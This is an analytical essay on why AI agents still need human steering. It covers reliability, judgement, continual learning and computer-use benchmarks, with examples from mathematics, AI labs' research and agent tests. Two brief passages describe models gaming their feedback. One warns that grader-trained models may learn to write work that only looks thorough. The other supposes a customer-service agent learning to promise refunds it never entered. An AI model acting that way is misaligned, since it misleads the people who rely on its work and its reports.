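With these costs, today's agents could plausibly fill in expense forms without being checked. The other two jobs need success rates too high to measure with as few tasks as METR has. For autonomous work with high stakes, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call for reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. They add that too much consistency is a problem in some uses, as when a writing assistant produces the same story every time.

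Programming needs much less reliability, because a person or a test usually checks the agent's work before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues credit this kind of review for the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable. By the formula, a test that takes almost no effort is worth skipping only if the agent almost never fails, but there is little reason to skip such an easy test anyway. Payments are harder to check, because the bank can confirm that the money arrived but not that the company owed it.

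## Is reasoning or judgement what is missing?

An agent that never made a slip could still recommend the wrong supplier. It might calculate every price correctly and then choose the cheapest firm, even though late deliveries cost the company far more than it saves on prices. The agent can calculate prices using reasoning, the ability to solve a stated problem. To decide that delivery matters more, it also needs judgement, the ability to choose what is worth doing and to recognise good work when there is no quick test for it.

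An example from mathematics shows how much reasoning and judgement can differ. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for more than thirty years. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), the model found its proof within six hours, and a proof-checking program confirmed it. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had solved the easier of two versions of the problem. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, explained that Erdős had left out an important assumption in two of his three papers on the problem, and that without it the problem follows from a known result. The proof was correct, but it took mathematicians to recognise that it didn't settle anything difficult.

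### Why training favours checkable problems

Reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers. In one round of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Checking an answer takes almost no compute, so developers can repeat the process for a huge number of problems.

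No program can check whether a supplier comparison gives enough weight to delivery times. Developers can ask experts to grade the comparisons instead, but experts disagree. OpenAI once had professionals from 44 occupations grade work by models and by people without knowing which was which. The graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). If each expert picks the better of two comparisons 70% of the time, fifteen would have to vote independently for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

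Waiting for real results is slow, and the results are incomplete. If the company signs with a supplier, it may need a year to find out whether the goods arrive on time, and it will never find out how the other suppliers would have done. Training on graders' opinions also risks teaching the model to write comparisons that only look thorough, since a grader with ten minutes may not notice the difference.

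Companies can also pay experts to write questions and good answers for a model to imitate. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who puts the spending on this material at billions of dollars. Imitation can teach a model what a good comparison looks like, but it is less likely to teach what the expert considered and rejected, because the finished answer seldom shows it.

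### What reasoning has achieved in mathematics

When a computer can check the result, a model needs much less judgement. It can try a thousand bad ideas and waste only computing power, as long as one idea passes the check. In these cases, better reasoning is almost enough on its own to make the model useful.

AI has improved quickly at this kind of work in mathematics. In November 2025 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but according to Spektrum the model had only found existing solutions online that others had overlooked. *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that eleven of the problems were marked "solved" with AI involvement between Christmas and early February 2026. Tao called these the "lowest hanging fruit" because they had simple proofs that used fairly standard techniques. At that time GPT-5.2 scored 77% on competition-level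 questions and 25% on open-ended research questions.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed it with an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean version runs to about 17 million lines, too many for a person to read.

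The organisations that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. Two tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Without that comparison, the checkers might have approved a proof of something easier, as happened with Aristotle. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers then ran several independent checkers on an exported copy, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

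The work took about six weeks. Alpöge, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), says he had been planning for the problem since he was a student and steered the project towards the right setting. He says Claude then supplied the decisive step, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and "far outpaced" him near the end. The checks confirm the theorem but not this division of labour, and Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, is the only source for it.

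If his account is right, Claude contributed an original idea to one of the hardest problems in mathematics, so models can do more than apply standard techniques. But the project needed little judgement about what to work on, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had already chosen the problem in 2000 as one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Choosing the approach needed the most judgement, and a person with years of preparation did that.

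Even in mathematics, people want more than a correct proof. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, told reporters that he was "super excited" but found the proof "slightly unsatisfying", and he pointed out that no human yet fully understands it. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. This task, too, could be checked automatically, because a computer can count the lines and confirm that the shorter proof still works, but mathematicians have to judge whether it teaches them anything.

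Crossing a threshold in mathematics would directly affect few people. Better reasoning would cause a wider jump in usefulness only if it carried over to work that many more people need. Programming is the most obvious case, since tests can check much of it. The rest of 2026 gives some idea of how far the gains spread beyond programming.

### High scores and ordinary work

If people had to steer agents mainly because of weak reasoning, the need for steering should have fallen sharply during 2026. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections couldn't account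 for most of the rise.

Scores also rose on a test designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into a simple game without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve essentially all of the games. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, it reported a score of 0.5% for the best model. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which removes the model's reasoning after each move. It scored 99.9% in a harness that kept the reasoning, and on 96% of levels it used fewer moves than a typical human tester, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

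In October, OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Business Standard also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. ARC Prize cautions that its games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the world. An employee's workday has no score to maximise, and a manager may change the rules partway through.

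This evidence weakens the case that reasoning is what is missing, but does not refute it. OpenAI's agents completed far more of those longer tasks alone in October than in March, and better reasoning may have caused some of the rise. Some failures have nothing to do with reasoning or judgement, such as when an agent lacks a password. But the scores do rule out the idea that agents only need to solve harder puzzles before people can leave them to work alone.

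Patel had described the same mismatch in December 2025. He wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but more useful only as fast as the pessimists did. He blamed the hundred small things that every job requires each day, which call for judgement and for knowledge of the particular workplace, and which differ from one day to the next. (His remedy is AI that learns on the job.)

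The remark has held up poorly for programming. Patel published it just before the surge in coding agents, when use grew much faster than scores. It has held up better for work that has no automatic check, such as writing. In the same newsletter that reports the shortened Riemann proof, Mowshowitz says AIs "remain remarkably bad at" writing, though this is one reader's opinion.

Better reasoning can also make judgement more valuable. Suppose a researcher spends two hours of a project choosing what to try and assessing the results, and eight hours carrying out the work. Halving the time for judgement would cut the project from ten hours to nine, so she could finish about 11% more projects. If agents did the eight hours of work in 48 minutes of her time, the same halving would cut the project from 2.8 hours to 1.8, so she could finish about 56% more. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are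 hardest to automate to take up a growing share of people's effort in its own research.

### Who supplies the ideas?

Research inside AI companies is the best place to look for missing judgement, because agents there already do much of the engineering. In March 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that AI could finish experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. But he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*).

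In September OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share. Counting text exaggerates how little planning the agents do, since a decision to drop a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

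For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers about the source of the main ideas behind two models, GPT-6 Astra (released in September) and GPT-6.2 Astra (released on 18 November). Infobae (2026) gives the answers by team. Pre-training is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour.

| Researchers | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
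|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | People supplied all the main ideas | Some ideas came out of conversations with Codex |
| Post-training and safety monitoring | People supplied all the main ideas | People supplied all the main ideas |

One pre-training researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Credit is hard to assign here, because someone else might have counted Codex's change as the main idea. Researchers also have an interest in remembering ideas as their own. A difference within one team between two models about eleven weeks apart could be the start of a trend or the result of which projects happened to succeed.

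The researchers also criticised the agents' "taste", their word for judgement in research. Infobae reports that some called the agents' output "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. According to iXBT, staff considered themselves better than AI at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

The small Princeton-led test with two unpublished papers supports the same conclusion. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the experts rejected both results. The agents' own reviews had caught many of the faults, so they seem to have been better at recognising a fault than at deciding it was serious enough to abandon the research direction.

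Anthropic's index of research automation measures how much of the execution people hand over to AI, so a rise in the index doesn't show that judgement is moving to AI too. The index rated Claude as "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, and people were involved in every task that Anthropic measured. Someone still decided to make each request, so the index could reach 100% without Claude ever choosing a research question. Anthropic also used its own models to do the rating.

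Agents have been very useful to these researchers despite lacking judgement. After an inquiry at Anthropic, METR attributed about 80% of the company's faster progress to the use of AI, according to Infobae. OpenAI reports that in a survey of 101 people in its research organisation, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. When the survey asked separately about computing power, the figure was 30% of the team's supply. Both trades were hypothetical, so the exact numbers mean little, but people who supply nearly all the ideas themselves evidently value help with carrying them out.

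### Could models learn judgement?

iXBT reports that an OpenAI pre-training researcher told the company he is better than AI at knowing which ideas deserve attention, but isn't at all sure this will last long. People acquire this kind of research taste from years of seeing which projects work, and a model might do the same if it had enough examples with known outcomes. AI companies have unusually good records of this kind because they run many experiments and keep the results.

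Developers can also make part of a judgement checkable by writing down what good work must contain. In one legal test, a model must find the relevant facts in a set of documents and produce work that meets every requirement of a detailed brief. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's model more than doubled the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. For a supplier comparison, the list might require delivery times, cancellation terms and a warning about any firm with a record of late deliveries. An agent could train on thousands of comparisons that come with such lists. But somebody has to write each list, and choosing what belongs on it is much of the judgement the employee's company pays her for.

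Judgement also covers small decisions, such as when to ask a question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model makes the right choice more often than its predecessors when instructions are ambiguous. It fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the result, and in Codex it can keep working while it waits for a reply. If this holds up in use, the agent would, for example, choose a layout itself but ask whether to include delivery costs. This kind of judgement is easier to learn than research taste, because users react within minutes and the same situations come up often.

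Models could improve steadily for a long time while researchers kept discarding their ideas. Sceptics can point out that people have said for years that models were about to develop taste, but those years of discarded ideas are consistent with steady progress. Suppose the quality of a model's ideas follows a bell curve, and each new model raises the average by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ideas vary. A researcher needs fifteen minutes to assess each idea and can use only those above a fixed bar.

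| Bar above the model's average | Share of ideas she can use | Her time per usable idea |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 185 hours |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 11 hours |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 1.6 hours |

If she needs eight hours to find an equally good idea herself, the first two models are useless to her as a source of ideas, while the third saves her more than six hours each time, even though the models improved by the same amount at each step. Judgement could therefore bring a jump in usefulness even if it improves gradually, and she could learn little about how close the jump was from the lack of visible results beforehand.

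The agent could help her find a usable idea sooner by sorting its own ideas first. Suppose the second model's review rejects nine in ten of the unusable ideas and none of the usable ones. She then reads about five ideas for each one she can use, which takes 1.3 hours instead of 11, slightly less than with the third model and no review. So recognising good work may matter more than producing better ideas on average. Mathematicians can already use Lean to check proofs almost perfectly, but agents are poor at judging their own work where no such program exists, as their confidence ratings in Princeton's tracker suggest.

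The gain could be larger in fields where a few ideas matter far more than the rest. Patel argues that the most capable people produce a disproportionate share of the value in office work. If so, comparing a model with the median worker overstates its current value, but its effect could be explosive once it matches the best workers. Judgement would then be worth more than the average time saved suggests, if the model's best ideas are that good and somebody recognises them.

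People's judgement is an imperfect standard too. Margondai and colleagues cite experiments in which a person and an AI system together often did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of these experiments used simpler systems than today's, so the size of the effect may be different now. But they give reason to doubt that keeping a person in charge of every choice will always improve the result, particularly if the person overrules the system when it is right.

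Interviews about who supplied an idea can't show whether agents' ideas are worse, because researchers seldom test the ideas they reject. A company could find out by running small experiments on a random sample of its agents' rejected ideas, mixed with ideas its researchers had chosen, and having people assess the results without knowing which were which. If the rejected ideas did nearly as well as the chosen ones, the agents' judgement would already be better than the researchers think, and the company could let them choose more of the small experiments. That result wouldn't justify letting agents choose large training runs, because a company can run only a few of those and a bad choice wastes months of computing.

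## Would agents that learn on the job be far more useful?

After a few months of comparing suppliers, a new colleague knows that the warehouse can't take deliveries on Fridays and that the finance director wants every price to include customs duty. An agent that had done as many comparisons would start the next one with the abilities it had on its first day, plus any notes its harness had kept. The colleague's lasting improvement is called continual learning, and Patel considers it the most important candidate for the next jump in usefulness.

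### Patel's argument

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. He had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they did not improve, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves.

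Patel compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. Each student leaves after making a mistake, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student has to read the notes and play the piece without ever having practised. Patel thinks no student will learn to play from the notes, however good they become.

Models do adapt within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's opening paragraphs for an essay, its later suggestions became good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He guessed that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He expected a "huge discontinuity" in models' value once they could learn on the job, because all the copies of a model could pool what each had learned.

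In December 2025 Patel added an argument based on AI companies' spending. They pay for practice environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build a financial spreadsheet. He reasons that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn such things at work, and that human-level AI is not close if they can't. But a company that expected its models to learn on the job in two years could still earn more in the meantime by teaching them spreadsheets now.

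Patel's example from biology is more persuasive. A biologist told an AI researcher that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel objects that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and would need another custom-trained model for each new small task. He accepts that common tools are worth teaching once, during training, but most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

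Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with Patel about continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Sutskever also claims that models generalise much worse than people. If he is right, better memory would solve only part of the problem. An employee who hears that one supplier's low price left out customs duty will check the next quotation for duty, insurance and other missing costs. An agent that generalises badly might remember this but apply it only to the first supplier.

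### Why a deployed model stays the same

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies normally keep the weights fixed after releasing a model. The model can use the employee's corrections while they are in its context window, but they don't change the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

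*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses the possible ways to learn in one formula:

(new weights, new stored state) = U(old weights, old stored state, experience)

U is the procedure that turns experience into changes to the agent. Stored state means the memories, skills and other information that the harness keeps outside the model. In most of today's agents, U doesn't change the model's weights, so all learning has to happen in the stored state.

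Companies have good reasons to leave a model's weights unchanged. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the cost of training equipment, the risk that the model will lose old skills, and the new round of evaluation and safety checks needed after every update. Those checks would be hard to avoid because, as *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out, many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume that the model doesn't change. If an agent learned every night, passing a test in January would be little evidence of how it would behave in March.

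The loss of old skills is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers had described it in neural networks by 1989. Different skills share the same weights, so adjusting those weights for a new task can make the model worse at an old one. A company can avoid this by retraining the model from scratch on old and new material together, but that is far too expensive to do every time a customer corrects an agent.

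*In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested a model that learned four tasks one after another by updating its own weights. After learning the other three, it retained 31% of its recall of the first task. The method confines changes to a limited space, and each update left about 82.5% of the remaining room for new learning. At that rate, twelve updates use up about 90% of the total (1 − 0.825¹²). The shrinking room is partly specific to this method, but forgetting is common to most methods.

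*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) suggests that a model retains some of the knowledge it seems to have forgotten. Researchers wrote twenty facts into a model one after another. When the model could no longer answer questions about a fact, the fact's original wording still typically kept 69% of the boost in probability that training had given it. In the worst cases, 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later, as if an employee asked for the first supplier's delivery time had given the fourth supplier's. If the model mostly has trouble retrieving what it still knows, the problem may be easier to fix than if the knowledge were gone.

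Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a stake in the claim.

### The substitutes

Developers can give an agent some of the benefits of experience in several ways, which differ in what the agent keeps from one job to the next.

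| Method | What it keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Long context: put records of past work in the context window | Exact details, including ones nobody thought important | Anything that doesn't fit, or that the model overlooks in a crowded window |
| Notes and memory files | Facts and rules that someone can put into words | The reasons behind a rule, and skills that are hard to describe |
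| Retrieval: search a large store for relevant passages | Much more material than a context window can hold | Anything the search doesn't find |
| Fine-tuning: train further on one customer's examples | Style and habits that are hard to describe | Some older skills, and anything that has changed since the training |
| Updating the weights during use | Potentially all of these, as experience arrives | Older knowledge, and the assurance that earlier tests gave |

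A longer context window helps less than its size suggests. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* notes that models can become incoherent well before the window is full. In one test, some models running a simulated vending-machine business suddenly went off course and lost large sums. A company would also have to record far more of what its staff do, since an agent can't read unrecorded conversations.

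Notes have a different weakness, which is that they can leave out something the model later needs. Patel found that Claude Code would undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary of their session didn't include the reason for it.

Developers who fine-tune a model can limit forgetting by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones alone. The founders of Engram, a start-up that Sequoia Capital interviewed for *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that it knows the company the way a long-serving employee does. But companies replace their models every few months, and weights trained for one model don't normally work in the next. Written notes can move to the new model unchanged.

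### What a remembered correction saves

The supplier comparison shows how learning would reduce steering. Suppose that six of the employee's ten interventions explain some unwritten rule of her company, such as the one about Friday deliveries, and that each takes fifteen minutes. The company has a hundred such rules, and each comparison involves six of them at random. An agent with no memory needs all six corrections every time. One that remembers needs a correction only when it meets a rule for the first time, so on job number n it needs an average of:

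corrections = 6 × 0.94^(n − 1)

| | First job | Twelfth job | Fiftieth job | Her time on these corrections over fifty jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that forgets | 6 | 6 | 6 | 75 hours |
| Agent that remembers | 6 | 3 | 0.3 | 24 hours |

The other four interventions remain, because they concern only the job at hand. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, as in the better case earlier, she starts out working 1.9 times as fast as she would alone. By the fiftieth job she is 2.9 times as fast, although the model is no more capable.

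Sharing corrections between agents would save much more time. If ten colleagues each do fifty comparisons with agents that forget, they spend 750 hours on these corrections. If their agents share one memory, each rule has to be explained only once, and the whole group spends 25 hours. This is a small version of the pooling that Patel expects, but it also means that one colleague's wrong correction makes all ten colleagues' comparisons worse.

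But if the employee already knows the hundred rules, she can write them down in a little over eight hours, at five minutes each. That is a third of the time it takes to teach them through corrections. An agent that learns is therefore most valuable for rules she would notice only when the agent broke them, and for skills she can't put into words.

### Is better memory enough?

Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up on notes and examples too early. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggests collecting examples of Patel's rewritten paragraphs and giving them to the model at the start of each session. He would also explain the reason for an improvement in a comment next to the code, so that Claude Code doesn't undo it. He adds that the teacher in Patel's saxophone example has more options than Patel allows. The notes can be hundreds of thousands of words long, the student can build tools,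 and the teacher can send the same student back in the same state as many times as he likes.

He also points out that training people is expensive. In many jobs, new hires lose money for their employer for years, and a doctor in the United States needs college, medical school and a residency first. Few companies have put comparable effort into setting up an agent, partly because a better model will soon arrive.

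Nathan Lambert goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for AI's current path. When researchers do solve it, he expects a new type of AI to emerge, separate from the language models companies are improving today. On this view, those models can keep getting more useful with better context and memory.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with Patel about how much human learning differs from that of AI models. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he guesses that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thinks models do this worse because they judge their own work poorly and learn less from each example, but he considers both differences of degree. He also thought other weaknesses kept agents from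 doing most useful tasks. Agents at the time couldn't match what a software engineer could do in three hours, and they usually failed because they were confused, which remembering the company's habits wouldn't have fixed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees with much of Patel's essay but expects AI to learn on the job sooner. He argues in a comment that AI able to outperform the best programmers would speed up research, including research on learning. He imagines a clumsy first version in which a company fine-tunes its model weekly, and later daily, on data from real jobs. Patel replied to this kind of argument in December, saying he finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover a method that people have sought for most of a century.

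The surge in coding agents around the turn of 2026 supports Mowshowitz and Greenblatt, because agents became far more useful without updating their weights as they worked. It doesn't refute Patel, who had made an exception for software engineering because so much of it is text. A new programmer can find much of what she needs in the code, comments and tests. The biologist's way of recognising a macrophage may not be written down anywhere, though a few hundred labelled slides might be enough to teach it.

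### Do agents improve with experience?

Several tests from 2026 measured whether an agent with fixed weights does better when it can use records of its earlier work. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a memory system, tested agents on simulated customer service at a bank. The agents attempted each of the 97 tasks four times. In every condition, they could search about 700 documents containing the bank's policies.

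After each attempt, one group of agents learned only whether it had succeeded. Another group also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agents then wrote a short rule to look up in later attempts. With Mistral Large, an open-weights model, feedback on success or failure alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory, and adding the corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised it from 25% to 40%.

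This resembles the situation of the employee, who learns more from a correction than from a complaint. But the agents repeated the same tasks, so they could succeed by recalling an answer rather than applying a lesson to a new task. Even with correct answers in its notes, Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had failed without memory.

The notes also helped other models. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points from Claude's notes, and Claude gained 7 from Mistral's. So a company that switches models can probably keep at least some of what its agents have learned.

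*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested learning more directly, with twenty new text games whose rules no model could have seen in training. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times. The researchers measured learning as the average score in the last few rounds minus the average in the first few, after scaling the scores to make the games comparable.

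| Claude Opus 5 with | Best score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No record of earlier rounds | 53.4 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier rounds | 60.9 | +11.4 |
| Claude Code as its harness | 81.8 | +27.1 |

As one would expect with fixed weights, the agent improved only when it had records. It improved a good deal with them, and most in a harness that let the model decide when to look back at them or run a calculation.

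Summaries sometimes hurt performance. In a game about making gems, one agent tried a combination of ingredients that failed, and its harness turned this into a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Complete records beat every method that condensed them when the model was Kimi K3, but two of the condensing methods reached higher peak scores with Opus 5, so the best approach seems to depend on the model.

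Li and colleagues emphasise that the best human players scored higher than any agent, with an average peak of 84.3. That figure counts only the best of the 21 to 30 students in each game. The average for the top five was 75.1, and Claude Opus 5 beat that in Claude Code. The top three students did recover better from setbacks, setting a new personal best 33% of the time in the round after their score fell, compared with 22% for the agents.

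The results on transfer are relevant to Sutskever's claim. When the characters and layout changed between rounds but the underlying rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast. Some agents remembered where a successful dish had been on a menu and chose the same position after the menu changed. Opus 5's rate of improvement fell by only about a seventh. Poor generalisation therefore seems to be a real weakness, but its severity varies widely between current models. The games also give a score within minutes, whereas real work, such as choosing a supplier, seldom gives such quick feedback.

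*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work. Experts from many professions wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, it has to find faults in an old chip design, then measure them, repair them and write a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 48% of the assignments and finished all five in 23% of the tasks, even with a second attempt after feedback.

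These scores may reflect how reliable agents are rather than how well they learn. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. Even with nothing to learn, an agent that met each requirement 97% of the time, independently, would pass only 44% of assignments. The best system also didn't get steadily worse over successive assignments. In tasks where it had passed the previous assignment, it passed the second 66% of the time, the third 69%, the fourth 85% and the fifth 70%. Learning may have helped it with the harder assignments, or the remaining tasks may have been easier. The paper acknowledges that telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with agents whose memory is reset before each task.

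### From memory to learning in use

So far, AI companies have mostly released agents with memory rather than agents that learn. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, agents in Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex follow fixed procedures for storing memories and skills, with some choice about what to keep and reuse.

DeepSeek's "Super-agent" design, published on 31 October 2026, extends this approach. Its router talks to people and assigns work to separate agents. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* reports that the router keeps a shared context, so a correction in one conversation could in principle reach work that began in another. The system keeps information it is likely to need soon in the context window. It finds older material by following links from a message to the discussion it belonged to and then to the work that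 followed, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 提出 Super-agent 架构设计*.

This could save the employee from repeating herself, but nothing in the published design makes the model itself improve with practice. DeepSeek's experiments measured how well the system scheduled work, and the company lists memory over months among the problems it hasn't solved. According to China Daily's *AI agents being given greater autonomy* (2026), the company also describes the design as an engineering exploration that is not available in its products.

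*Learning through Discernment* (2026) tries something closer to what Patel has in mind. A small model works with simulated users and updates its weights every night based on their reactions. Earlier methods had gone through only one round of improvement on fixed tests, so there were no results over weeks of updates to compare it with.

Its two test settings show why users' reactions can mislead. In a simulated shop, the user knows whether the agent bought the right thing, but in simulated customer service, the customer sees only the conversation and not the database. A customer may therefore thank an agent for a refund it never entered, and a model that learned from thanks alone could learn to promise refunds without entering them.

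### Recognising the threshold

Progress may be gradual even if continual learning matters as much as Patel believes. By December 2025, he expected no single breakthrough. He compared the problem to learning from examples in the context window, which researchers are still improving years after GPT-3. He also expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand agents doing a consultant's work would learn far more than the next thousand. In the example of the hundred company rules, most of the saving also comes early.

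A company could still see a jump in usefulness if an agent isn't worth using now because it needs the same corrections repeatedly. This is most likely for jobs that recur often and depend on many local rules. Learning on the job would matter little to someone who needs one supplier comparison a year.

A company could test whether agents have crossed this threshold by running two copies of the same agent in one department for three months. Both would get the new-employee handbook, but only one would keep what it learned from each job. The company would assign jobs to them at random and compare how many corrections each needed and how good its work was. It would also need to repeat some early jobs at the end to check for forgetting.

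The agent with a memory would have to need far fewer corrections on new jobs, perhaps half as many after a dozen jobs, as in the example of the hundred rules. It would also have to beat a third copy whose handbook staff updated by hand. If it didn't, the company could get the same benefit by writing better instructions.

Customers' behaviour might reveal the threshold sooner. Companies now switch to a better model soon after it comes out. If agents had learned a great deal by updating their weights, some companies would keep an older model that had adapted to their business instead of switching to a more capable one.

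## Does it matter whether agents can use ordinary software?

The employee's agent can prepare most of a supplier comparison from files, but it can file her expenses only by filling in boxes and clicking buttons on the company's website. Many ordering portals, government forms and old accounting programs work the same way. An agent that can't operate them has to hand those steps back to her.

Suppose that setting up a new supplier takes ten steps, and three of them, spread through the job, happen in programs of this kind. Each takes her only five minutes, but the agent has to stop and wait for her three times. If she gets to each step an hour late on average, the job takes three hours longer, and the agent can't finish it overnight. As with the small hotel that needed someone awake all night, much of the benefit would come only when the agent could operate all three programs.

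### How an agent operates a screen

An agent uses a computer in a loop. A program called the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which chooses an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing a date. The harness carries out the action, waits for the software to respond and takes another screenshot. Some harnesses also supply an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the loop in OSWorld, a widely used test. The loop runs until the agent finishes, the program crashes or the agent reaches its step limit. A script then checks the machine's final state to decide whether the agent succeeded.

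To enter one receipt, the agent has to recognise the right button, work out where to click, notice that a form has opened and put the amount in the correct box. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click, so if a reminder pops up, the agent may click on that instead.

### From two-minute tasks to whole jobs

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented a revision of OSWorld, which the lab first released in April 2024. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists scores of 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75% for GPT-5.4. R&D World (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0% by June 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) showed the best complete agent system at 90.2% in August.

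The human baseline is 72.4%, according to a secondary source, gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. If that figure is right, models overtook people on this test in the first half of 2026. But a typical task takes a person about two minutes and seldom involves more than one or two programs, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can do a whole job.

In June, the same group and its collaborators released a much harder test, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim much like our employee's. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, and find the claimant's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user before submitting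 the claim.

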